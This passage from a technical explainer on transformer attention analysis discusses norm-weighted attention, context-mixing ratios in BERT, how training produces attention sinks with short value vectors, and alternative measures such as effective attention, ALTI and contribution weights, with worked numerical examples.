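They left the contrast for future work, but their results for separate layers suggest an explanation. Assigning the links to the output word instead of the input word doesn't change anything the model computes, so the same layer has the highest norm in both cases. That is evidently layer 2, which tends to attend to the German counterpart of the English word the decoder has just taken in. Most of these links are wrong when they are assigned to the output word, which is the next English word. The best links for the output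 word come from layer 5, which has a lower norm.

Individual heads show the same reversal. In one training run, the rank correlation between a head's average norm and its error was −0.44 when the error was measured against the input word and 0.56 when it was measured against the output word. A high norm can therefore identify a head or layer that adds a lot of information from the German sentence, but not which English word that information concerns.

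Choosing a single head this way is also less reliable than choosing a layer. With the input word, the head with the highest norm had an error between 23.6% and 25.7% in four training runs, but 77.5% in the fifth.

### How much a position takes from other tokens

All these scores compare the terms within an attention head or layer. They leave out the vector each position already has in the residual stream, which is often much longer than anything attention adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation to include this vector.

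In BERT, each layer adds the attention output to the stream vector x_i and then applies layer normalization to the sum, y. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of y, which depends on all the tokens at once. But once the model has computed that number, it divides every token's term by the same amount. If y_j is one term of the sum, its part of the normalized output is

g(y_j) = γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

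where m(y_j) is the mean of the term's entries, s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole sum, γ is a learned list of scaling factors, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. These parts add up exactly to the output, apart from a learned constant.

The terms then fall into two groups. Let c_i be the sum of the parts that come from other tokens, and p_i the sum of the parts that come from position i itself, through the residual stream and through its attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

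r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖c_i‖ + ‖p_i‖)

Suppose attention brings in a vector of length 3 from other tokens and one of length 1 from position i itself. Counting attention alone, the other tokens' share is 3/4, or 75%. If we also count the position's residual stream vector, and it has length 10 and points the same way as the position's own attention term, that share falls to 3/14, or about 21%, ignoring normalization.

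The measured averages are similar. The table gives them for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a later model of the same type.

| What the calculation counts | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms of attention and the residual stream | 22.3 | 19.6 |
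| Norms of attention and the residual stream, after layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

The half-and-half calculation comes from Abnar and Zuidema, who assumed in 2020 that attention and the residual stream matter equally. The calculation therefore can't give more than 50%.

Norm-weighted attention overstates mixing between tokens because it leaves out the largest term, the residual stream. In BERT-base, replacing weights with norms lowers the mixing ratio by only 12 points, while adding the residual stream lowers it by another 63. Norm-weighted attention can still describe what a head moves, but not how much this changes the position's own vector.

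Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the attention output is so short. The value and output matrices shrink their inputs, to an estimated 0.88 times their length in an average layer of BERT-base, and much of the attention goes to tokens with short vectors. The first reason doesn't hold in general. In RoBERTa-base, the matrices lengthen their inputs by an estimated factor of 1.30, yet the mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. These estimates are rough because they assume that all the heads in a layer have identical attention weights.

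Layer normalization lowers the ratio a little further in both base models, because its learned scaling shrinks the attention terms more than the residual stream. In RoBERTa-large the ratio barely changes, from 19.8% to 19.7%.

The ratio stayed low across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It varies with model size and is 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large. A low ratio in each layer can still add up to a lot of mixing. If every layer replaced 19% of a position's content, only about 8% of the original would remain after 12 layers. Real vectors don't combine so simply, but the calculation shows why one layer's ratio doesn't describe the whole model.

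The ratio also varies with the kind of token. In BERT-base's middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for [MASK], the token that stands in for a hidden word, compared with 15–20% overall. A higher ratio for [MASK] makes sense because BERT has to work out the hidden word from its context.

Word frequency is also related to the mixing ratio, which concerns the token that receives information, whereas the 2020 result concerned the token that supplies it. In BERT-base, the correlation between frequency rank and the mixing ratio was −0.54, so common words tend to draw more on their context and less on their own content. The correlation was stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), but close to zero in BERT-medium (−0.02) and positive in the three smaller models (0.19 to 0.42), so the pattern is not a general property of transformers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only larger models have enough capacity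 to learn to discount common words.

### Which results carry over to decoder-only models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder and generate text from left to right. The best-supported finding in these models is the mismatch between attention weight and contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found heads that put much of their attention on the first token even though it contributes very little to the output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), whose experiments include training GPT-2 models, reports the opposite mismatch, in which tokens that receive little attention can have value vectors with very large norms.

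Researchers have also adapted the calculations that include the residual stream to decoder-only models. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) extends GPT-2's norm-based attention to include the residual connection and layer normalization, and uses it to help predict how long people take to read words. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) rederives the decomposition for Llama and Qwen models because the existing formulas applied only to models like BERT. Being able to use the method on decoder-only models does not show that the mixing ratio is equally low in them.

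*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether the residual stream also dominates outside BERT. It includes small versions of two decoder-only models, GPT-2 and OPT, and extends the norm calculation to feed-forward networks. In most layers of BERT and GPT-2, the residual stream vector was more than twice as long as the vector the feed-forward network added to it. The early layers of GPT-2 were an exception. The residual stream's dominance therefore isn't peculiar to BERT, though this comparison concerns the feed-forward network's output instead of attention's.

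Word alignment does appear in decoder-only models, but the evidence comes from attention weights. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the weights over all 32 layers of a language model fine-tuned for translation. In its German-to-English example, each English token tended to attend to the same German token, "in", so the average gave no usable alignment. Selecting particular heads works better. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small set of heads that match source words to target words in every model they studied. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random other heads had little effect.

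Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. For each language pair, they chose the eight heads in Google's Gemma-4 E4B whose largest weight among the source words best matched known alignments. The system holds back a translated word if those heads point to a source word that hasn't arrived yet. In a diagnostic test, only 17% of the drafted words' attention went to source words, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt. The system avoids this problem by comparing only the weights on source words, much as Ferrando and Costa-jussà excluded the final tokens. It selects heads and links by weight alone, so its success doesn't show whether using norms would improve the selection.

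The link between word frequency and vector length has weaker support. The 0.75 correlation comes from BERT-base, which was trained to fill in missing words using the context on both sides. A model trained to predict the next word may discount common words for different reasons. The related pattern in the mixing ratio also disappears or reverses in smaller BERT models, so there is little reason to assume that the correlation holds in a decoder-only model without measuring it.

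## How training produces heavily attended tokens with short value vectors

Most current language models have a token that, like BERT's [SEP], receives heavy attention but has a short value vector. It is usually the first token in the text. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured the first token's value vector in five open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). For each head, they divided its length by the median length in that head. The typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model, so the first token's vector was roughly 3 to 20 times shorter than an ordinary one. The first token was an outlier, since the other tokens' lengths were close together within each head.

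Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call this pattern a value-state drain. They measured value vectors after multiplying by the output matrix, so their "value state" is the transformed value vector f(x_j). They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 128 Wikipedia passages, each cut to eight tokens. In layer 24, almost all the attention went to the start token that opens every input. That token's transformed vector was much shorter than the other tokens' on average across the model's heads and layers. In one head of the first layer, its length was already close to zero. No information has moved between tokens before that layer's attention, so the short vector there must come from the start token's own embedding.

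A short value vector can still make the largest single contribution if its attention weight is high enough, as with the sinks in diffusion language models. Mudarisov and colleagues checked which token had the highest product of attention weight and value-vector length at each position. In about 60% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 51% in Gemma 7B, the first token ranked highest more often than either the current token or all other tokens combined. The share was smaller in the other three models.

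### A task that needs attention only after certain characters

To find out how the pattern arises, Guo and colleagues designed a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence is a start token followed by characters from a set of 64. After most characters, the next one is sampled with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are three common characters ("t", "e" and the space), called triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h".

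A feed-forward network can learn the fixed probabilities by itself because it receives the current character as input, but only attention can retrieve the character before a trigger. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a single attention head and a feed-forward network, then zeroed each part in turn. Without the feed-forward network, the model still copied far better than chance, but its other predictions became almost random. Without the head, copying failed and the other predictions were unaffected.

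The trained head attends to the preceding character at triggers and mostly to the start token elsewhere. The start token has the shortest value vector. Guo and colleagues describe the head as active at triggers and dormant elsewhere. They found heads in Llama 2 that switch similarly, including one whose switching depends on the type of text.

The model was close to its best possible predictions within 1,000 training steps, but attention to the start token kept rising and that token's value vector kept shrinking long afterwards.

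### Mutual reinforcement

Guo and colleagues explain this pattern with a feedback loop. Attention that a head doesn't need adds little to its output if it goes to a token with a small value vector, so training increases the attention that token gets. Once many positions attend heavily to the token, anything in its value vector affects all of them, so training removes whatever does harm. This shrinks the vector further, and training then directs even more unneeded attention to the token.

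They analysed the loop in a simplified model whose feed-forward network already gives the correct probabilities p_v after each non-trigger character v. Training can change only the start token's attention score a (the number that goes into the softmax) and its value vector β. All other tokens have a score of zero at these positions.

Value vectors in this model have one entry for each character in the vocabulary, and they add directly to the scores from which the model predicts the next character. The vector for character k has only one entry that can be non-zero, ξ_k, which makes another k more likely. If k has appeared M_k times among the n characters so far, the model's output is

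log p_v + (e^a β + M∘ξ) / (e^a + n)

where M∘ξ is the vector with entries M_k ξ_k. The first term alone gives the correct probabilities. The M∘ξ part is leakage: softmax gives every character some attention, so the head slightly favours characters that happen to be common in the passage.

The first part of Guo and colleagues' Theorem 2 holds β fixed with all its entries equal. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the score then grows as

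a(t) = ½ log t + a bounded term

The factor of ½ arises because the extra loss is proportional to the square of the leakage. When a is large, the leakage is proportional to e^(−a), so the extra loss and the gradient that increases a are both proportional to e^(−2a). Solving da/dt = C e^(−2a), where C is a constant, shows that a grows as ½ log t. The attention that goes to tokens other than the sink falls as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as much training. The gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, which fits the slow rise after the model has learned the task.

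The second part holds a fixed and lets β change. The vector then tends to

β* = (mean of β(0) + e^(−a) × mean of M∘ξ)·1 − e^(−a) M∘ξ

where β(0) is the starting vector and 1 is a vector of ones. If a is large, the terms with e^(−a) almost disappear, and every entry ends up close to the average of the starting entries. For random starting entries centred on zero, that average is small. With 64 characters, the vector's length typically falls by a factor of about √64, or 8.

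In the full one-layer model, the start token's lead in attention score grew roughly as predicted between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The lead then grew faster before levelling off at around 100,000 steps, which the formula does not predict. Guo and colleagues trained that model with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, so an exact match with gradient flow was unlikely.

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, describe the same loop using gradients. If z_i is a head's weighted average at position i and L is the loss, then

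∂L/∂v(x_j) = Σ_i α_ij ∂L/∂z_i

A sink receives an attention weight near 1 from many positions, so its value vector receives almost the full gradient from each of them. Consistent with this, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that value gradients in trained models spike at the first token. A large gradient explains why the vector can change quickly, but not why it shrinks. In the toy task, it shrinks because unequal entries make the predictions worse.

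### What the sink's value vector cancels

The theorem's third part lets a and β change together. Any combination of the form

β = c·1 − e^(−a) M∘ξ

is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and gives the lowest possible loss. Here a and c can be any numbers. Putting this β into the head's output shows why:

(e^a β + M∘ξ) / (e^a + n) = (e^a c·1 − M∘ξ + M∘ξ) / (e^a + n) = [e^a c / (e^a + n)]·1

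The two M∘ξ terms cancel, which means the sink's value vector cancels the leakage from the other tokens. The remaining vector's entries are all equal, so it doesn't change the final softmax's prediction.

Suppose the vocabulary has three characters. The passage so far contains the first one three times and the second once, and each ξ_k is 1. If the start token gets 90% of the attention, the leakage is (0.075, 0.025, 0). With c = 0, the start token's vector is about (−0.083, −0.028, 0), and multiplying it by 0.9 gives the negative of the leakage.

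With c = 5, the start token's vector is about (4.92, 4.97, 5), which is almost 100 times as long. The head now adds 4.5 to every entry, and the predictions stay the same. But the start token's share of the norm-weighted attention rises from 44% to 99%. Almost all of the vector's length comes from a component that the rest of the model ignores.

The simplified model can also reach its lowest loss without heavy attention on any token. With a = 0, each of the five tokens gets 20% of the attention, and the value vector β = (−3, −1, 0) still cancels the leakage perfectly. This vector is about three times as long as an ordinary character's, so the lowest loss doesn't require a short vector either.

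The trained models still ended up with large scores, probably because the theorem treats the character counts as the same at every position, whereas real counts vary. In a left-to-right model, the start token can't see the text after it, so its value vector is the same for every passage. That vector can cancel the average leakage, but only a larger attention score can reduce the part that varies.

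*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* supports this reading with a proof about its own trigger task, where the content is drawn at random for each input. Any single-layer softmax model with a low enough loss must have a sink at every non-trigger position, however it was trained. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one position.

The size of c depends on initialization, because gradient flow leaves the average of β's entries unchanged. It also depends on which other parts of the model are trained. With a trainable feed-forward network, Guo and colleagues found that the start token's value became a "non-negligible bias term" instead of shrinking to zero. The value shrank only when they added another trainable matrix after it. A feed-forward network could learn to subtract such a constant, which would remove the pressure to shrink it.

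Real models show some evidence of cancellation. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from the others, with a median cosine similarity of about −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models. The negative sign agrees with the formula, which for c = 0 predicts a vector opposed to the average leakage. But the opposition is weak and could have other causes.

### Evidence from language models in training

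Guo and colleagues expect the loop in any head that meets two conditions. The model must be able to predict the next token well without the head in some contexts, and the head must need the other tokens' value vectors in other contexts, which keeps training from shrinking them all.

Guo and colleagues looked for it in OLMo 7B, which has public weights from many points in training. On the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first token and the first period together quickly came to receive between 90% and 100% of the attention in layer 24, and stayed in that range. All the tokens' value vectors shrank early on. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of the first token and the first period shrank much further, while the first token's lead in attention score grew roughly logarithmically. Guo and colleagues still list the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models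 as inconclusive.

The evidence better supported another prediction, that every non-trigger position gives the sink the same score at the theorem's stationary points. To test this, researchers added 128 random tokens to the prompt, one at a time, and recorded the score each gave to every earlier token. The scores for the two sinks varied much less than those for the other tokens.

The period was a less reliable example on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues tracked the two most-attended tokens in each head across 128 Wikipedia passages. These two tokens received nearly all the attention, but only the passage's first token ended up with an unusually short value vector.

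These checkpoints show attention and vector length changing together, but not that either causes the other. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tests half the loop more directly, using models trained with an extra learned key in each head. When this key had a zero value vector, the sink moved to it from the first token. When its value vector was made longer, the sink moved back to the first token. Adding an extra value vector without a key had no effect on the sink. Training therefore does favour sending spare attention to places with short value vectors.

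In a toy task, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) varies a factor γ that scales the update attention should make at certain flagged tokens. The sink became stronger as γ approached zero, but it also appeared when γ was well defined and non-zero, so a head can develop a sink even when its target update isn't zero.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients to short value vectors. V-scale suppresses massive activations, which are extremely large entries in a sink token's residual-stream vector, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the sinks persist. Their persistence doesn't rule out the feedback loop, because V-scale acts most strongly on vectors that are already short.

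### What happens when heads have another way to write nothing

If the loop depends on softmax forcing a head's attention weights to sum to one, then giving the head another way to output nothing should weaken the loop. The table lists five changes to the architecture, and its last column gives the length of the vector that token j contributes to position i.

| Change | Heavy attention to one token | Short value vector | Length of contribution |
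|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU attention | Disappears in toy models | Disappears in a toy model | α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, with weights that need not sum to 1 |
| Gate on each value vector | Disappears in a toy model | Disappears in a toy model | g_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖ |
| Gate on the head's output | Mostly disappears in language models | Not settled | G_i α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖ for one gate per head |
| Learned score in the softmax | Moves to the learned score in some heads | Zero by design for the learned score | α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, without rescaling the weights |
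| Added sink token | Moves to the added token | Moves to the added token | α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, including the added token |

ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. On the Bigram-Backcopy task, Guo and colleagues found that a ReLU model learned both kinds of prediction within 200 steps. As their account predicts, the start token's attention didn't grow and its value vector didn't shrink. They also cite *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, which found that replacing softmax with sigmoid prevented sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters.

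**Gates on value vectors.** Bu and colleagues multiply each token's value vector by a gate between 0 and 1:

g_j = σ(v(x_j) W_g), z_i = Σ_j g_j α_ij v(x_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function and W_g is learned. On the same toy task, the gated model had no universal sink, and the start token's value vector stayed about as long as the others. A gate computed from the token's input x_j instead of its value vector reduced both effects but didn't remove them.

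Bu and colleagues argue that their gate works better because closing it cuts off the gradient to the sink's value vector. But their formula for the input-based gate contains the same factor g_j, so closing that gate also cuts off the gradient. Their argument therefore doesn't explain the difference between the gates in the toy results. Their comparisons in BERT and the small language model OPT-125m measured prediction quality and extreme activations, not attention and value length.

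In a model with these gates, a token could have a large attention weight and a long value vector and still contribute nothing because its gate, g_j, is zero. Norm-weighted attention therefore has to include g_j, or it could identify the wrong token as the largest contributor.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a gate after the head has averaged the value vectors. The gate depends on the position receiving the information. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The Qwen3-Next model uses this kind of gate.

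*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked models with and without the gate during training. The first token's value gradients became large in the ungated models, in the same middle and late layers where the sink appeared, but stayed much lower in the gated models, although some attention to the first token remained. This fits the loop, but the gradients don't show whether the first token's value vector returned to an ordinary length.

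If a head has a single gate G_i at each position, the gate scales all the tokens' contributions equally. It leaves their ranking within the head unchanged but can alter comparisons between heads or positions. A gate with a separate number for each entry requires a different calculation:

α_ij ‖(g_i ⊙ v(x_j)) W_O‖

where g_i is now a vector. This can change the ranking of tokens, and a token no longer has one transformed value vector that applies to every position attending to it.

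**Learned scores in the softmax.** *ReLIC* (2024), a study of AI agents that act in simulated environments, describes a simpler version of the learned score in gpt-oss-120b. In this version the score is fixed at zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a learned score b also acts as a gate. If it takes a fraction s_i of the attention at position i, then

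y_i = (1 − s_i) Σ_j α̃_ij f(x_j), with 1 − s_i = σ(log Σ_j exp(s_ij) − b)

where s_ij are the ordinary attention scores and α̃_ij are the weights on real tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. (The formula leaves out any value bias.) An ordinary softmax head does almost the same thing if its first token has a vector close to zero: the more attention that token gets, the less the head writes. Using the rescaled weights without the factor 1 − s_i would make a nearly silent head look fully active.

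The evidence on whether learned scores remove the first-token sink is mixed. Fu and colleagues report no sink in the models of this type that they show. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in its middle layers. The paper suggests that the model still needs the first token to supply a constant vector, because the learned score has no value vector to supply one.

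*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports tests in which the learned score absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned score out of their final model, partly because it didn't clearly improve predictions.

By contrast, the extra key in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* took over the sink completely. One possible reason is that a learned key's score depends on the query at each position, whereas gpt-oss has one fixed score per head. No experiment here isolates that difference.

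In diffusion language models, the attention sink moves between tokens as the model fills in the text. Zhang and colleagues kept the sink in one place by adding a token that every other token can attend to but that attends only to itself. In the middle layers, this token received a large share of the attention and had a much shorter value vector than the other tokens.

The extra token also improved the models. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the reasoning test HellaSwag rose from 35.2% to 48.9%. Placing the token at the end of the text worked about as well as placing it at the start. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model with the extra token's value vectors fixed at zero, accuracy was 48.8%, so being able to learn a small cancelling vector had no obvious benefit.

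### Avoiding too much mixing

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that attention sinks help a model avoid over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information from different tokens, so many layers could make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. Attending to a token with a short value vector limits this by leaving the receiving position mostly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues find that context length, depth and how training texts are packed together all influence the sinks.

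This explanation is mostly compatible with mutual reinforcement. It explains why a deep model would benefit from heads that write little, while Guo and colleagues describe how training produces them. But over-mixing across layers can't be the only cause, because the one-layer Bigram-Backcopy model also develops a sink with a short value vector. In that model, the harm comes from its one layer leaking into predictions that are already correct.

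### Why the first token

Mutual reinforcement has to start with some token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) identify an advantage that the first token has in left-to-right models, besides being visible to every later position. It can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Later positions average value vectors that point in different directions, which makes their outputs shorter. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64.

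The feed-forward networks in the first two layers detect this difference and make the first token's residual-stream vector very long and point it in nearly the same direction for every text. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tests the role of mixing by repeating one token many times, so that all the value vectors are identical and averaging them changes nothing. In Llama 3.2 3B, sinks and massive activations then appeared at later positions too.

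Normalization helps explain how one of the longest vectors in the residual stream can produce one of the shortest value vectors. Before each head, it removes the vector's length and keeps its direction. Since that direction is nearly the same in every text, a head's key matrix can map it to a high attention score while its value matrix maps it close to zero. In a three-layer toy model, Guo and colleagues found that zeroing the first layer removed the long residual vector and returned the next layer's attention scores and value lengths to normal. But attention sinks don't require long residual vectors. When Guo and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the long vectors disappeared and the sinks remained.

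In Llama models, the start token attracts attention more because of its position than because of its embedding. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama 3.1 8B's input, the share of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, and almost all of the change was in the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this larger drop to Mistral's sliding attention window. Because the window moves past the first token in long texts, they argue, the model learned to rely on the start token's embedding instead of its position.

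Sinks also have short value vectors in BERT and in diffusion language models, where the first token has no positional advantage, so position can't explain the short vectors in general. Guo and colleagues' toy model also formed sinks without a start token, with attention going to triggers and delimiters rather than to the first character.

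## What length leaves out: direction and cancellation

A long vector can have little effect if other vectors in the same sum cancel it, or if it points in a direction that later layers don't use. Norm-weighted attention still counts such a vector as a large contribution.

The norm of a token's weighted vector, α_ij f(x_j), doesn't show how much of the output the token supplied, because vectors can partly cancel when they are added. Suppose two tokens' weighted vectors are (3, 0.5) and (−3, 0.5). Each is about 3.04 long, but their sum is (0, 1), so most of their combined length of 6.08 cancels out. Both tokens still matter, since deleting either one would move the output by 3.04.

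Direction also matters after the sum, because later layers multiply the residual stream by matrices that amplify some directions and shrink others. If the next layer multiplies a vector's first entry by 0 and its second by 100, then (10, 0) becomes (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) becomes (0, 10). Ranking the original vectors by norm would put (10, 0) first, even though it has no effect in that layer.

### Length is not information

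Kobayashi and colleagues use the word "information" loosely when they treat the norm as the amount of information a head collects from a token. In information theory, the information a vector carries about something is how much seeing the vector reduces uncertainty about it, usually measured in bits. A vector that is (10, 0) for every token carries no information about which token it came from, despite its length. A vector that is (0.1, 0) for singular nouns and (−0.1, 0) for plural ones carries one bit about grammatical number if the two are equally common. Multiplying this vector by 100 adds no information, since the two cases were already distinct.

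Length does help when something interferes with the signal. A difference of 0.2 may get lost in rounding errors, or among much larger vectors that other heads write in the same direction. Whether it gets lost depends on the vector's length along that direction compared with the interference, which its total length doesn't show.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested how well BERT's internal vectors preserve the identity of the token they started from. They trained a function to map each vector back to its input embedding, then checked whether the nearest input vector in the sentence was the right one. They concluded that a token's identity lies mainly in the vector's direction. They studied the vectors that pass between layers, not the value vectors inside a head.

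### Effective attention

The same paper introduced effective attention, which deals with one kind of cancellation. Put the transformed value vectors of the d_s visible tokens in the rows of a matrix T. If a is the row of attention weights for one position, the head's output is aT. Some other row n may satisfy nT = 0, which means that the vectors cancel exactly when added in those proportions. Adding n to the weights then leaves the output unchanged. All such rows form the left null space of T, and effective attention removes the part of a that lies in it:

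a⊥ = a − (projection of a onto the left null space of T)

The null space grows with text length. If value vectors have d_v entries, no more than d_v of them can be linearly independent, so the null space has at least d_s − d_v dimensions. In BERT, that means at least 64 dimensions for a text of 128 tokens and at least 448 for one of 512. In a left-to-right model, d_s counts only the tokens visible at that position, so effective attention usually equals raw attention at early positions, even in a long text.

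Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, checked this in a one-layer model trained on film reviews. The number of independent vectors rose with review length until it reached 64, then stayed there. They also argued that Brunner and colleagues had overstated how freely attention weights can vary. A head computes its weights from queries and keys of limited size, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative patterns that would give the same output. This objection doesn't change the calculation of effective attention, which need not be a pattern that any head could produce.

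In the three-token example, with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and vectors (−0.1, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the null space consists of multiples of (40, 1, 0), since 40 × (−0.1) + 4 = 0. The effective attention weights are about −0.003, 0.130 and 0.050. They still give the output (0.52, 0.10), but the first token's weight has fallen from 0.80 to nearly zero.

Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that produces the same output. A short vector needs a large weight to make much difference, so this set relies on longer vectors instead. That probably explains why two peaks in average attention disappeared when Brunner and colleagues applied the method to the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. One was for [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, and the other was for punctuation in the last layers. Periods and commas still generally got more effective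 attention than [CLS] or [SEP].

Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights that actually affects the output. This is true of the row of weights as a whole, but not of each token's weight separately. In the example, the part removed is about (0.803, 0.020, 0). Removing only the first token's 0.803 would change the output by 0.08. Removing the second token's 0.020 as well cancels that change, so the output stays the same.

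Effective attention also treats vectors that almost cancel very differently from vectors that cancel exactly. If the head had three dimensions and the first token's vector were (−0.1, 0, 0.001), the three vectors would be linearly independent and the first token would keep its full weight of 0.80. The method leaves the weights on the two opposing vectors at the start of this section unchanged, although most of their length cancels.

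Negative weights, such as the first token's −0.003, are hard to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposed a variant, "efficient attention", that removes only combinations whose weights add up to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. Such combinations are certain to exist only if there are more than d_v + 1 tokens. The three-token example has none, so its weights stay at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

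Naim and Asher also say they have proved that the new weights can't be negative, but a small example contradicts this. Take three tokens with one-entry vectors of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The projection gives new weights of about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. They add up to 1 and give the same output, 0.15, but the third is negative.

### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compare each token's vector with the output itself. Their method is called ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. If t_ij is everything token j adds to the output o_i, ALTI first measures the Manhattan distance between the two, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries:

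d_ij = ‖o_i − t_ij‖₁

It then converts small distances into large scores:

score_ij = max(0, ‖o_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖o_i‖₁ − d_ik)

A token scores zero if its vector is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this measure to the norm. First, in 500 sentences from film reviews, the attention blocks' output vectors pointed in similar directions, but the token vectors that made them up were much more spread out, especially in the early layers. Two token vectors of equal length could therefore relate to the output very differently. Second, a few entries in these models' vectors are far larger than the rest, and the Euclidean norm gives them even more influence than the Manhattan distance does because it squares every entry.

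ALTI covers the whole attention block, including the residual stream and layer normalization, so t_ij for a position's own token includes the residual vector already at that position. Multiplying the score matrices of successive layers traces each position back to the input tokens. The formula also works for a single head. In the three-token example, the output has a Manhattan length of 0.62, and the three weighted vectors are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.52 away from it. The first token scores 0 because its distance exceeds the output's length. The second scores 0.44/0.54, or 81%, and the third 0.10/0.54, or 19%.

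Cunningham and Cirone object that a distance can't tell vectors that reinforce one another from vectors that cancel. This is partly right. The first token gets a zero because it points away from the output, but a token with no effect at all would get the same zero. (The formula they print for ALTI also leaves out the attention weight, which the original includes.)

Strong cancellation can make the formula undefined. If two weighted vectors are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0), with a length of 1. The first vector is 2 away from the output and the second is 3 away. Both distances exceed the output's length, so both vectors score zero and the formula divides zero by zero. This is unlikely in a full attention block, where the residual stream usually makes up most of the output, but it could happen in a single head.

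### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone measure how much of the output each token supplies along the output's own direction. With f_j short for f(x_j), a token's contribution weight is

c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij f_j⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = α_ij · (‖f_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f_j)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The weighted vectors add up to o_i, so their dot products with o_i add up to ‖o_i‖², and the contribution weights sum to 1. If every vector pointed in the same direction, they would equal the normalised norm-weighted scores.

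In the three-token example, the output has a length of about 0.53. The factors are as follows.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.19 | −0.98 | −0.15 |
| Second | 0.15 | 7.55 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.05 | 3.78 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Measured along the output's direction, the second token supplies 111% of the output, while the first token, which receives the most attention, cancels 15%. Norm-weighted attention gives the first token a 10% share but can't show that its contribution opposes the output.

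Because contributions can be negative, they are not shares in the usual sense, and they can become very large when the weighted vectors mostly cancel. If the weighted vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.99, 0), their contribution weights are 100 and −99. A few such positions could dominate an average.

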